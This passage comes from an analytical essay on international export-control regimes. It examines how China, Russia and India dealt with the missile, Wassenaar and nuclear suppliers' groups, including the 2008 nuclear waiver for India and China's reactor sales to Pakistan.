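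Rasmussen argued in 2007 that the refusal was unhelpful and that members should help China bring its controls up to standard. He noted that they had admitted Russia and Ukraine in the 1990s, though those countries and Brazil had found that membership did not guarantee equal access to American space technology. The two camps disagreed over whether membership should reward good conduct or help produce it. The sales after each promise support treating membership as a reward. But refusal did not improve China's conduct either, because it left the United States with the same sanctions that had already failed to stop the trade.

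By 2016 China's interest had cooled. When India joined the regime that June, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was "assessing the effectiveness" of the regime. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2016) took this as a sign of second thoughts after 12 years without consensus on China's application.

### Adherents of the missile regime

Under the members' terms for adherents, quoted in WorldECR's *Ringing the changes*, a state must notify the regime in writing that it has established matching controls and commit to controlling every item on the list, including any added later. China never met these terms. The State Department recorded in 2005 that China had accepted the 1987 guidelines but not the list, and Kan adds that it was unclear whether China accepted the stricter 1993 guidelines.

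The four recognised adherents to the MTCR, Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia, were all seeking membership in 2006 and were not invited to join, so adherence has been a substitute for a seat. They get public recognition and some contact with the regime's chair, who reported on dealings with Estonia and Latvia in 2017. They have no vote, and they cannot attend meetings as observers because the regime has no observer category, according to MTCR's *Membership*. Adherents therefore agree to apply future rules that they will have no part in writing. Members give up less because they can block changes they dislike. Adherence can lead to a seat, as it did for Bulgaria, which joined in 2004.

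According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Israel, Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia follow the rules on a less formal basis. Israel's promise matters more than Cyprus's because Israel makes missiles. Carlos Sersale di Cerisano, an Argentine diplomat who led a visit to Israel as the regime's chair, told JTA, a Jewish news agency, that Israel was "implementing all MTCR guidelines" without being a member. That is a favourable judgement from an official who wanted other states to do the same, and the regime does not inspect anyone. Pakistan also says it follows the guidelines voluntarily, but the regime does not list it as an adherent. Zamir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador, told Dawn that Pakistan should keep its options open and avoid the obligations of membership.

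### Which promises held

The table compares the main promises by three features that might explain compliance. It leaves out the adherents because there is too little public evidence of their exports.

| Promise | How precise was the text? | Domestic rules | What the state could lose | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1951 | Vague on Swedish goods | Instructions to firms, tied to COCOM's lists | American materials | Firms refused orders; some re-exports leaked |
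| Switzerland, 1951 | Limits on many strategic goods | Export licensing | American goods | Exports stayed low, partly for other reasons |
| Switzerland, 1980s | Precise for re-exports | Certificates, licences and penalties | Western technology | Worked where the exporter asked for a certificate |
| China, 1992 | Referred to the regime's guidelines | None specific to missiles | Satellites and supercomputers | M-11s reached Pakistan that year |
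| China, 1994 | Precise, but only for complete missiles | None specific to missiles | Satellite launches | Sales of complete missiles ended; sales of parts continued |
| China, 2000 | Broad, with no list | Promised, published in 2002 | Satellite launches | Sales of parts continued |

Precise wording made the clearest difference for China. Its government disputed what its 1992 promise covered, then stopped selling complete missiles once the 1994 text defined them by what they could do. But the precise definition also let Chinese firms see what they could still sell. The Swiss limits of the 1980s had a similar weakness, because they were set in exact sums of money, regardless of how advanced a machine was. Sweden's assurance was vague, but it worked better than its wording would suggest because the government gave companies a definite list.

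Domestic law turns a government's promise into a duty for firms and gives other governments a standard for judging compliance. China's 2002 regulations show that such laws are not enough when officials cannot find offenders or are unwilling to punish them. Switzerland also prosecuted few cases, but the officials who reviewed applications knew most of the importers and could check that goods had arrived.

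What a supplier stood to lose mattered in every case, and the neutrals had more to lose. They depended on American supplies, but they also feared the Soviet Union, which may explain part of their compliance. China valued its ties with Pakistan and Iran, and sometimes linked missile restraint to American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States also weakened its own threat by lifting sanctions in exchange for a new promise before it could see whether China would keep it. Some penalties were too expensive to use. When the United States imposed sanctions on NORINCO again in September 2003, the law also required a ban on other Chinese imports worth an estimated $12 billion a year, but the Bush administration waived the ban.

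## Admitting a rival: Russia and China

Russia made a promise about missile exports in 1993 and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime two years later. China made similar promises but was not admitted. Russia also helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, and China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. In each case, the existing members had to decide what to ask of a supplier they distrusted before giving it a vote and a veto.

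### Rocket engines for India

The missile regime's members wanted Russia's commitment because Russia had inherited an advanced missile industry and badly needed export income. The first dispute was over a 1991 contract, worth about $350 million, between Glavkosmos, the state organisation that sold Soviet space technology, and the Indian Space Research Organisation. Glavkosmos had agreed to supply rocket engines and the technology and training India needed to build its own. The engines were cryogenic, meaning they burned hydrogen that had been liquefied at extremely low temperatures.

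India said it wanted to launch communications satellites. *Missile Technology Sale Draws U.S. Sanctions* (Scherr, 1992) reports the State Department's answer that space rockets and missiles use virtually identical technology, so the rules had to apply whatever the purpose. On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both organisations. For two years they could not receive licensed American exports, sell to the United States or win US government contracts. American officials said they might waive the sanctions if the deal ended.

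Indian critics reasonably objected that liquid hydrogen boils away too quickly for a missile that uses it to stand fuelled and ready to fire. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) adds that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. The American case was stronger on the training and production equipment, which Indian engineers might have used on other rockets.

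In June 1993 the Clinton administration threatened Russia with further sanctions but also held out the prospect of "billions" in space contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993). In July Russia agreed to freeze and renegotiate its contract with India. It could still sell some engines, which one official valued at only $2–3 million each, but not the means of making them. It also agreed to bring its export controls into line with the regime's rules and apply for membership by November.

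On 2 September 1993 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a memorandum in which Russia, not yet a member of the regime, promised to follow its "criteria and standards" (White House, *U.S.-Russian Missile Export Controls Agreement*, 1993). They also signed an agreement that let Russia launch American satellites commercially, and a statement on joint work towards a space station. A U.S. official presented all three as one package and put the missile memorandum first (White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official*, 1993). The United States planned to pay Russia $400 million for space work over four years. According to Zaborsky's *U.S. Missile Nonproliferation Strategy Toward the NIS and China* (1997), Russia could at first launch nine American satellites into high orbit by the end of 2000. In 1996 the two governments raised the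 limit to between 16 and 20.

Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, told his parliament that American goodwill was worth about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. He added that cancelling the Indian contract would remove a possible competitor in the launch business, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). Koptev was defending an unpopular decision and had reason to make the bargain look good, but his estimate was reasonable. By 1999 a joint venture between Lockheed and two Russian firms had sent about $1.5 billion to Russia, according to its president's testimony in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Has the Russian Space Launch Quota Achieved Its Purpose* (1999).

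Russia suspended the contract in October 1993. It later agreed to sell India four engines and possibly three more, without the technology, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. Indian scientists said they already had drawings of the engine. Some American officials suspected that Russia had transferred important technology before the settlement, though the chief US negotiator denied it. Even if India had the drawings, it did not successfully launch a rocket with its own cryogenic engine until 2014.

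### Russia inside the missile regime

Russia joined the regime in the second half of 1995 on better terms than many other applicants. The United States exempted Russia and China from its usual demand that applicants give up their longer-range missiles, according to Carnegie Moscow Center's *Global Control System Too Comprehensive* (2001). Membership also protected Russian firms from most missile sanctions under American law. Zaborsky thought the Russian government mainly wanted to ensure that the regime was not aimed at Russia.

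Russian suppliers reportedly sent Armenia eight Scud launchers and 24 missiles in 1996, and in January 1997 Israeli officials told the United States that Russian firms and institutes were helping Iran develop medium-range missiles. According to press reports, the help included special steels, guidance parts, engine technology and the use of wind tunnels. In July 1998 Iran tested the Shahab-3, with a range of at least 1,300 kilometres. American and Israeli officials believed that Iran had based it on a North Korean missile and improved it with Russian help. A commission appointed by Congress and led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, described Russia's help to Iran's missile industry as "broad, essential assistance".

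The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Missile Technology and Nuclear Reactor Transfers to Iran* leaves open whether the Russian government encouraged the sales or was unable to stop them. The government at first denied any sales, then in September 1997 officials reportedly said firms had acted without its consent. The following January, Koptev said that 11 of the 13 cases the United States had raised had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, and that Russia had stopped the other two. But newspapers reported that Russia's security service had helped recruit missile scientists to work in Iran.

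Russian law did improve. A decree of January 1998 banned exports of goods or services that the seller knew would go into weapons of mass destruction or missiles to deliver them, even if the items were not on Russia's control list. In July the government opened criminal investigations into nine organisations, most of them state-owned. In 1999 parliament passed an export control law with criminal penalties.

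American pressure explains these steps better than membership does. The decree reportedly followed a telephone call from Gore. Russia announced the investigations two days before Congress was due to vote on overriding President Clinton's veto of a bill that would have required more sanctions. The United States cut off aid and trade to seven of the nine organisations, and penalised three others in January 1999. Arms Control Today reported that Russia called the new charges "completely groundless".

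The limit on satellite launches became the strongest source of pressure on Russia. From early 1998 the United States refused to raise it above 16 launches until Russia did more about Iran. John Holum, a senior State Department official, told senators in 1999 that high-level protests had not been enough, but that costs to space companies had got the Russian Space Agency's attention. Lockheed's joint venture complained that its partners had sold nothing to Iran and that customers were demanding the right to cancel. Holum replied that if the United States punished only the guilty firms, Russia might police the companies that did business with Americans and leave the others free to supply Iran. In July 1999 the administration raised the limit to 20 because of Russia's new law and policies, although Holum said Russia had not yet solved the problem.

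Russia's admission had therefore weakened one source of American leverage, the missile sanctions law, but left another, the limit on Russian launches, in place. If the United States had given Russia unlimited launches in 1995, it would have had less to offer when the dispute over Iran began.

### From COCOM's target to Wassenaar's founder

When COCOM's members agreed in 1993 to replace their regime, they had a practical reason to include Russia, their former target. The new arrangement would cover conventional arms, and excluding Russia would have left a major exporter free to sell them. Russian arms exports doubled from $1.7 billion in 1994 to $3.4 billion in 1996.

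In January 1994 the American and Russian foreign ministers issued a statement that welcomed the plan and recorded Russia's wish to join. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), American officials said in spring 1994 that they would oppose Russia's entry while it sold weapons to Iran. By early 1995 the United States still would not accept Russia, and the other COCOM members would not start without it.

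Gore and Chernomyrdin ended the deadlock in June 1995. Russia promised not to sign new arms contracts with Iran or sell it equipment for reprocessing nuclear fuel. It could still deliver the weapons Iran had already ordered if it finished by the end of 1999, and the United States agreed not to impose sanctions over those deliveries. Russia also kept its $800 million contract to build a nuclear power station at Bushehr. The two governments did not publish the agreement.

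The other states admitted Russia to the negotiations that September, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. The first full meeting, in April 1996, broke off before the members had agreed on every point, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. They approved the rules in July.

| Rule | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Communist states | None named |
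| Who approves a sale | All members, for embargoed goods | The exporting government alone |
| When members learn of a sale | Before it, if they must consent | Usually afterwards, in reports every six months |
| Selling what another member has refused to sell | One objection was enough to refuse an exception | Allowed, but for sensitive dual-use goods the seller must tell the others within 60 days |
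| Changing the control list | Consensus | Consensus |

The biggest loss in the move from COCOM to Wassenaar was the power to block another member's sale, which COCOM governments had rarely defied. A Wassenaar member may approve a sale that another has just refused, a practice known as undercutting. It must report the sale only if the goods are sensitive dual-use items essentially identical to those another member refused to sell in the previous three years.

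Russia's entry was not the main reason for this change. COCOM's members had decided to let each government make its own licensing decisions from January 1994, more than a year before they admitted Russia to the talks. France and Germany joined Russia in opposing an American proposal that members give advance notice of arms sales to dangerous regions, and US officials acknowledged that no other government wanted it. Most members also preferred a general aim of security and stability to the American idea of naming target countries. A successor made up only of former COCOM members would probably have been weaker than COCOM too, though perhaps easier to strengthen later, since Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked a 1999 American proposal to ban undercutting.

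Russia only partly kept its promise about Iran. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese, 2000) reports that it sold Iran about $200 million of weapons between 1996 and 1999 and missed the deadline for completing old orders. The Clinton administration argued that Russia had at least signed no new contracts for "advanced" weapons (*Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*, Arms Control Today). A State Department spokesman credited the promise with limiting "the number and quality" of the arms that reached Iran.

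In November 2000 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told the United States that Russia would withdraw from the understanding on 1 December. He blamed publicity during the US presidential campaign, in which Republicans accused Gore of making a secret deal. A US official called this a pretext and said Russia wanted to be free to sell. Russia kept its seat after withdrawing the promise it had made to gain entry.

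### China and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China was a recognised nuclear power with a growing nuclear industry, and it supplied Pakistan, which had not accepted full-scope safeguards. The group's members hoped membership would bind China to their rules. But China's past sales of nuclear technology had already led to American sanctions. The CIA reported in November 2003 that China's policies had improved, but suspected that China might still be cooperating with other countries' nuclear programmes. While the group was considering China's application, the press reported that Libya had obtained nuclear weapon designs of Chinese origin from Pakistan.

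Kerr and Boese report in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* that China applied to join the group on 26 January 2004. The members admitted it on 28 May. China had already done much of the legal work. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and a government paper of December 2003 described nuclear control lists similar to the group's. The members apparently did not require China to give up its plans in Pakistan.

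Zaborsky recorded the debate in Washington over China's admission. Bush administration officials supported it in public, but some, including John Bolton at the State Department, opposed it in private. Henry Hyde, chairman of the House committee on international relations, asked whether China would hinder the group's work as Russia had. John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state, replied that he did not expect China to cause the same difficulties.

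China also had a commercial reason to join. It planned to spend up to $35 billion on 30 power reactors over the next decade, and American companies wanted some of the business. Senior US officials said they would continue to link nuclear trade with China to its export record and its membership of the group. By June 2004 the United States had granted 20 export licences under a nuclear cooperation agreement that took effect in 1998.

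#### The reactors at Chashma

China had already built Pakistan a power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab province, which began operating in 2000. The 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards bars members from selling Pakistan more reactors, because Pakistan accepts inspection only of particular plants, including the Chinese reactors. But the rule exempts agreements that early members made before April 1992 and that later members made before they joined.

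China has justified supplying reactors to Pakistan in two ways. According to Zaborsky, it said in 2004 that it could build two more because it had announced them three weeks before joining. Hibbs reports a broader claim by China that it concluded the supply agreements for all its reactors there before 1992.

The 2004 argument fits the wording of the rule, at least for a reactor already under contract. It also cannot have surprised the members, since Zaborsky cites a trade report from that March in which American officials said joining would not oblige China to scrap its Pakistani reactor. Critics thought the timing defeated the purpose of admission. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Arms Control, a research organisation in Washington, asked, "What's the point of having them in the group?"

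The broader claim has become harder to defend as China has built more reactors in Pakistan. The second reactor at Chashma opened in 2011, and the third and fourth followed in 2016 and 2017. China completed two reactors near Karachi in 2021 and 2022. Each is more than three times as powerful as the earlier ones at Chashma and uses a design that did not exist in 1992 or 2004. Work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

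The two sides disagree about what counts as an earlier agreement. If a general promise of nuclear cooperation is enough, China can keep adding reactors indefinitely, but if the agreement must cover a particular plant, the exemption probably ends with the second Chashma reactor. The United States took the narrower view in 2010, arguing that reactors beyond the projects China declared when it joined would need the whole group's approval. Many other members also objected to the sales. But China has not published the agreements it relies on, and the group cannot formally rule against China without China's consent.

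International inspectors can monitor the reactors, so the direct danger of Pakistan using them to make weapons is limited. The larger damage is to the 1992 rule, which was meant to make nuclear trade a reward for accepting full-scope safeguards. Pakistan has obtained six large power plants without accepting them. Russia had earlier defended its disputed fuel sales to India by arguing that refusing would create a safety risk.

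### Gains and costs

Admission brought members more information, but outsiders cannot easily judge the value of that information because the regimes keep their exchanges confidential. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, credits Russia's membership of Wassenaar with making its exports somewhat more transparent. It also says that Russia has tended to use the exchanges to gather intelligence, and that its record on sales to unstable regions did not improve as members had hoped.

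The legal gains are easier to see, but they came at different stages. China wrote its export laws before it joined the nuclear group, while it was seeking seats in two regimes, so the hope of admission may have helped. Russia's export law came four years after it joined the missile regime, when the United States was withholding satellite launches. Once a regime has admitted a country, it needs some other reward or penalty to obtain further changes.

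Restraint in sales was limited. Russia sold India engines but not the technology to make them, and it may have sold Iran fewer advanced weapons between 1995 and 2000. China's membership in a nuclear export-control regime did not stop the sales that most worried its critics.

The drawbacks of admission also differed. The missile regime's members did not loosen its rules for Russia, but they admitted a country with a large missile force, and the United States gave up most of its automatic sanctions. In the nuclear group, the main drawback was the exception China claimed for Pakistan. Wassenaar's rules were loose for many reasons besides Russia. In all three regimes, the newcomer gained a lasting veto in return for promises that it could later interpret narrowly or abandon.

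Nobody knows what Russia and China would have sold from outside the regimes that admitted them, so it is unclear whether exclusion would have worked better. The closest comparison is between Russia, which joined the missile regime, and China, which did not. Russia promised to follow the regime's rules in 1993, and China made a narrower promise in 1994. Both received satellite-launch business in return. Firms in both countries reportedly went on to supply Iran's missile programme, and both governments passed stronger export laws after American pressure, Russia in 1999 and China in 2002. This suggests that membership made little difference to sales of missile parts.

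The comparison is weak, however, because the members did not offer the two countries the same terms. Russia's government was also struggling to control its industry in the 1990s, and China had close military ties with Pakistan. Membership might have reduced Russia's sales, and admitting China might have reduced its sales too.

Comparing a country's conduct before and after admission would not settle the matter either, as the case of Ukraine, another heir to the Soviet missile industry, shows. Ukraine promised in 1994 to follow the missile regime's rules but refused to give up its own missiles, and in 1997 there were reports that it had agreed to sell missiles to Libya. It joined in 1998, after the United States stopped demanding that it give up its missiles. Any later improvement in its conduct could have come from membership or from the easier terms.

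Withholding a seat had a clear effect only in the Wassenaar negotiations. The United States kept Russia out of them for more than a year and obtained the promise on Iran. It could not have held out much longer without delaying the new regime, because its allies would not begin without Russia.

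## Acceptance by states outside, and the exception made for India

Russia and China could bargain for seats because members wanted to restrain Russian and Chinese sales. Most other countries buy restricted goods but make few of them, so they have had little to offer in return for a say in the rules. Regimes still need their cooperation, because a buyer with weak laws can pass goods on to a country the controls target. India was the hardest case. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and in 2008 it exempted India from its most important rule.

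### The complaint

For decades India was among the strongest critics of the regimes. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, recalls in *India and Non Proliferation Export Control Regimes* (2018) that his government saw them as a way to keep advanced civilian technology from developing countries and another form of neo-colonialism. A few suppliers met in private and set conditions for buyers they had not consulted. India wanted all governments to negotiate the rules together, in agreements that treated every country alike.

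The legal part of the complaint rests mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises its parties' right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear uses. Countries that agreed under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons argue that accepting inspection already entitles them to this exchange, and that a private group has no right to add conditions.

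Iran used this argument to justify its uranium enrichment, claiming that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had systematically denied it technology and fuel. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reports that the claim appealed to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries. Iran's version was self-serving, since it had secretly bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network. But some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group shared the underlying worry. Turkey, for example, objected to "subjective" criteria in the group's draft rules on enrichment and reprocessing exports.

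Chemical exports raise a similar question. Every member of the Australia Group also belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors and list of controlled chemicals. Other parties to the convention have asked why the group still needs a separate, private list. Sood answers that a small informal group can update its list faster than a treaty body.

### The suppliers' reply

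The suppliers answer that the treaties do not oblige anyone to sell. SIPRI (2024) confirms this and adds that the treaties set conditions, such as effective safeguards on sensitive nuclear technology. Buyers can fairly respond that a joint refusal is more serious than one seller's refusal, because it may leave them with no other supplier.

How much this matters depends on whom the suppliers refuse. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has said, in a document Hibbs quotes, that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. If so, countries that accept full-scope safeguards have lost little. Outsiders cannot check the claim, because members report their refusals only to one another.

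Western governments also argue that controls help trade, because exporters are more willing to sell to a country that will guard the goods. They cite studies showing that countries with export controls trade more in high technology. The causation may be reversed, since a country with a large high-technology industry has more reason to adopt controls and more officials to run them.

The nuclear group has also tried to look less like a cartel, for example by calling its members "participating governments". The United States sponsored seminars in 1997, 1999 and 2009 to explain the group's work, according to Bano, who studied India's dealings with the group. Recent chairs from Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have promised more attention to the needs of developing countries. As a result, outsiders know more about the rules, but they still have no vote on them.

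### Resolution 1540 and the copying of control lists

Many countries adopted the suppliers' rules while this argument continued. In April 2004, two months after Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540. It requires every state to adopt and enforce laws, including export controls, to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or the materials to make them. The resolution is binding, so governments that had never accepted the regimes now had a legal duty to do much of what regime members had agreed to do.

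The Security Council did not supply a list of goods to control, but the regimes already had detailed ones. The United States and the European Union ran training programmes that led many countries to adopt the regimes' lists. India passed its own law in 2005, which covered technical know-how as well as goods and regulated brokers and shipments passing through the country.

Resolution 1540 did not fully resolve the complaint about who writes the rules. The Security Council has only 15 members, and the five permanent ones, which can veto its decisions, are the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. But UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the council's decisions, while states outside the regimes have made no such promise to them.

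### China's resolution on peaceful uses

In 2021 China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and declares that control arrangements should be "transparent and open to participation by all States". The non-binding text urges governments to drop restrictions that conflict with their obligations and asks the secretary-general to collect their views.

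The assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists 27 sponsors, including Pakistan. Four of them (China, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan) were members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

China said it wanted a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" system of export controls. Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that its representative also drew attention to the "abuse" of such controls. Many governments suspected that China's real grievance was US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Opponents replied that the regimes' lists and guidelines benefit every country and that nobody had shown that they measurably affect development. Some later blamed China's policy of military–civil fusion, which aims to pass civilian advances to the armed forces and so makes any sale to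 a Chinese company a possible sale to the military.

States could vote for the resolution without opposing the regimes. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) said it had voted in favour because UN discussions would complement the regimes' work. SIPRI found that many of the states that supported the resolutions or abstained already applied the regimes' control lists. It thought their grievances were perhaps more about US and other Western national controls and sanctions than about the regimes.

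China has since won more support. Its second resolution received 94 votes in 2022 and its third received 105 in 2024. The 2024 text criticised "unilateral coercive measures" but dropped the demand that the regimes open to all states, calling only for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". Brazil, the outgoing chair of the nuclear and missile regimes, switched from abstaining to voting in favour, and Argentina from abstaining to voting against.

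SIPRI saw few signs that the votes had harmed the regimes' work. It worried more that developing countries might eventually stop adopting the lists. India, which by then belonged to three of the regimes it had once denounced, abstained on the resolutions.

### How India's position changed

India began to reconsider its position on export controls in the 1980s, when it learned that dual-use chemicals from Indian manufacturers were reaching Iran and Iraq, where armies were using chemical weapons. It introduced controls on such chemicals in 1993, published lists of other sensitive goods in 1995 and combined them into a broader system in 2000. After testing nuclear weapons in May 1998, it called itself a responsible nuclear weapon state and promised strict export controls.

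The United States imposed sanctions over the tests but had lifted most of them by the end of Bill Clinton's presidency. George W. Bush's administration wanted India as a strategic partner and, Hibbs writes, as a counterweight to China. On 18 July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would work towards full civil nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian plants to inspection.

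The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards was an obstacle to nuclear trade with India, because India would not open its weapons plants to inspectors. In December 2006 the US Congress passed the Hyde Act, which changed American law to allow the trade, but only if the group first agreed by consensus.

### The waiver of 6 September 2008

The group met in Vienna in late August 2008 without reaching agreement and met again on 4 September. France, Britain, Russia and Japan supported the American draft. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They wanted all trade to end if India tested another weapon, and a ban on selling the country enrichment or reprocessing technology. India insisted on a "clean" exemption.

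*Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni, 2008) lists further conditions that members had reportedly considered. The table compares all these conditions with the final text, which the IAEA published in *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008).

| Condition | What the waiver provides |
|---|---|
| Trade ends if India tests | Members consult if any of them asks; no automatic end to trade |
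| No sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology | The existing guideline, which only urges restraint |
| India signs the treaty banning all nuclear tests | Members note India's voluntary moratorium on testing |
| India stops making explosive material for weapons | Members note its readiness to work towards a treaty on the subject |
| Members review India's record regularly | Members report approved sales to one another at each annual meeting |

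The United States persuaded some governments to drop the ban on sensitive technology by pointing to a general rule under negotiation. That rule would limit sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, excluding India without naming it. The group adopted treaty membership as a criterion for these sales in 2011.

On 5 September the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement to reassure the group. John Rood, the chief American negotiator, credited it with providing "necessary reassurance and momentum". Talks that night went on until 2.30 a.m. *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008) lists Austria and Ireland as the remaining opponents by then, and the Arms Control Association adds New Zealand.

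China had proposed no amendments but insisted that the group answer the six countries' concerns. Its president, Hu Jintao, declined a call from Singh but spoke to Bush. The Chinese delegation then stayed away from the last day's meeting, so the others could reach consensus without China having to approve the waiver or block it alone. One diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with "complete silence" and that many delegates had felt pressured by the Americans.

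#### What India promised

The waiver refers to these commitments, most of which Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, had repeated the day before:

- India would place the civilian plants it chose under permanent IAEA safeguards.
- It would sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider powers, for those plants.
- It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.
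- It would match its export controls to the group's lists and follow the group's guidelines.
- It would continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and support talks on a treaty to end production of explosive material for weapons.

Few of these promises were new. Robert Einhorn, an American non-proliferation specialist cited by Bano, had told Congress that most of the steps India pledged in its 2005 deal with the United States restated existing positions, and that Resolution 1540 already required effective export controls. The important new promise was to allow inspections. Srivastava calculated that the plan put 14 of India's 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards. The other eight and the weapons plants stayed outside.

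India also kept its freedom to test nuclear weapons. In a statement recorded by the Parliament of India, Mukherjee said the country had "the sovereign right to test" and that the voluntary moratorium was its only restraint. Other governments read the waiver differently. New Zealand said a test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan said the logical consequence of a test would be to end trade.

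These declarations do not bind the group. A joint cut-off would require consensus, so a single supplier could block it, although each government could still end its own sales. American law requires the United States to stop exports after an Indian test unless the president intervenes. Squassoni pointed out that American firms could therefore lose the market while their competitors kept selling.

### Trade after the waiver

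Congress gave final approval to the American agreement with India in October 2008. Since the waiver, India has signed nuclear cooperation agreements with at least ten member governments, but none of the 12 nuclear plants it planned a decade ago with American and French companies had materialised by 2024. Officials from the supplier countries told Hibbs that the largest obstacle was the terms on which India would hold suppliers liable for accidents, under a law it passed in 2010.

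Some suppliers also moved slowly. Australia, which has about 28 per cent of the world's uranium, at first refused to sell to India and signed an agreement only in 2014. Dutta's *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (2026) reports that on 9 July 2026 the two governments announced that they had settled the last administrative details and that exports could begin. In August, The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026) reported that India intended to let private and foreign investors into its nuclear industry.

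The most serious objection to this trade was that imported uranium would let India reserve its own limited supply for bombs. Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, argued this and warned that Pakistan would respond by making more bomb material. Inspectors could confirm that imported fuel stayed in civilian reactors, but they could not control what India did with its own ore. How much the imports helped the weapons programme depends on whether a shortage of uranium had been holding it back.

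### Pakistan's and China's arguments

Pakistan wanted a similar arrangement with the United States but did not get one. Its export record was much worse because of Khan. After the waiver, Pakistan could still argue that members had made an exception for one nuclear-armed country outside the treaty and should now set terms that any such country could meet.

Sood believes the waiver also emboldened China to announce new reactors in Pakistan. The agreements for the third and fourth reactors at Chashma date from 2009, the year after the waiver, which fits his view. However, China justified the sales by citing its earlier commitments to Pakistan, not the waiver. The waiver probably made the sales easier to defend politically, since the United States had just pressed the group to relax the same rule for its own partner.

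### India joins three regimes

The United States announced in November 2010 that it intended to support Indian membership of all four regimes. India applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2015. That October nearly every member favoured admission, but Italy blocked it because of an unrelated dispute over India's prosecution of two Italian marines who had shot dead two Indian fishermen. The two governments settled the dispute between themselves, and India joined in June 2016.

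India became the 42nd member of the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the 43rd of the Australia Group in January 2018. China belonged to none of the three regimes, so it could not block India's admission.

India's conduct as a member has drawn mixed reviews. It chaired Wassenaar's plenary meeting in 2023. But soon after joining the missile regime, it agreed to produce a long-range cruise missile with Russia, and Western governments that had supported its admission criticised the project. An official from a member of the nuclear group told Hibbs that in the other regimes "India has been difficult". This is weak evidence, because the official gave no details, citing the confidentiality of the regimes' proceedings.

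### The blocked bid for the nuclear group

India applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. Sartaj Aziz, a Pakistani foreign policy adviser, said that Pakistan had prepared its application months earlier and waited for India to go first.

Since 2001 the group has considered five factors when it judges applicants. One is membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a regional equivalent, which neither country had. India and the United States stressed that the group had only to weigh these factors and had never made them strict requirements. The group's history supported their argument, since France and Japan had not ratified the treaty when they helped found the group, and Argentina joined the group a year before it joined the treaty. Opponents could answer that every current member is a party to the treaty.

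China proposed that members first agree on a formula for all states outside the treaty, and only then consider particular countries. India wanted the group to judge it on its own record. The order mattered because, under the consensus rule, a country admitted first could veto later applicants. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, assured members that India would judge other applications on merit. Members could have barred the first entrant from voting on later applications, but that would have weakened the consensus rule.

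The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Seoul in June 2016 and did not admit India or Pakistan. Sood lists seven members besides China that had reservations, including Austria, Brazil and Turkey, though some accounts say China alone stopped India. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, then drafted criteria that any applicant could meet. One member objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the draft favoured India over Pakistan.

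Both applications were still pending in 2024, when Hibbs reported that many members did not favour admitting either country and that neither India nor China was pressing for a decision. India was still seeking support in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

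The waiver already lets India buy reactors and fuel, and members could withdraw it only by consensus, so India needs a seat less than it might appear. Membership would bring recognition and a vote on future rules. For now, the chair consults India about changes to the guidelines India has promised to follow, which puts it in much the same position as the missile regime's adherents.
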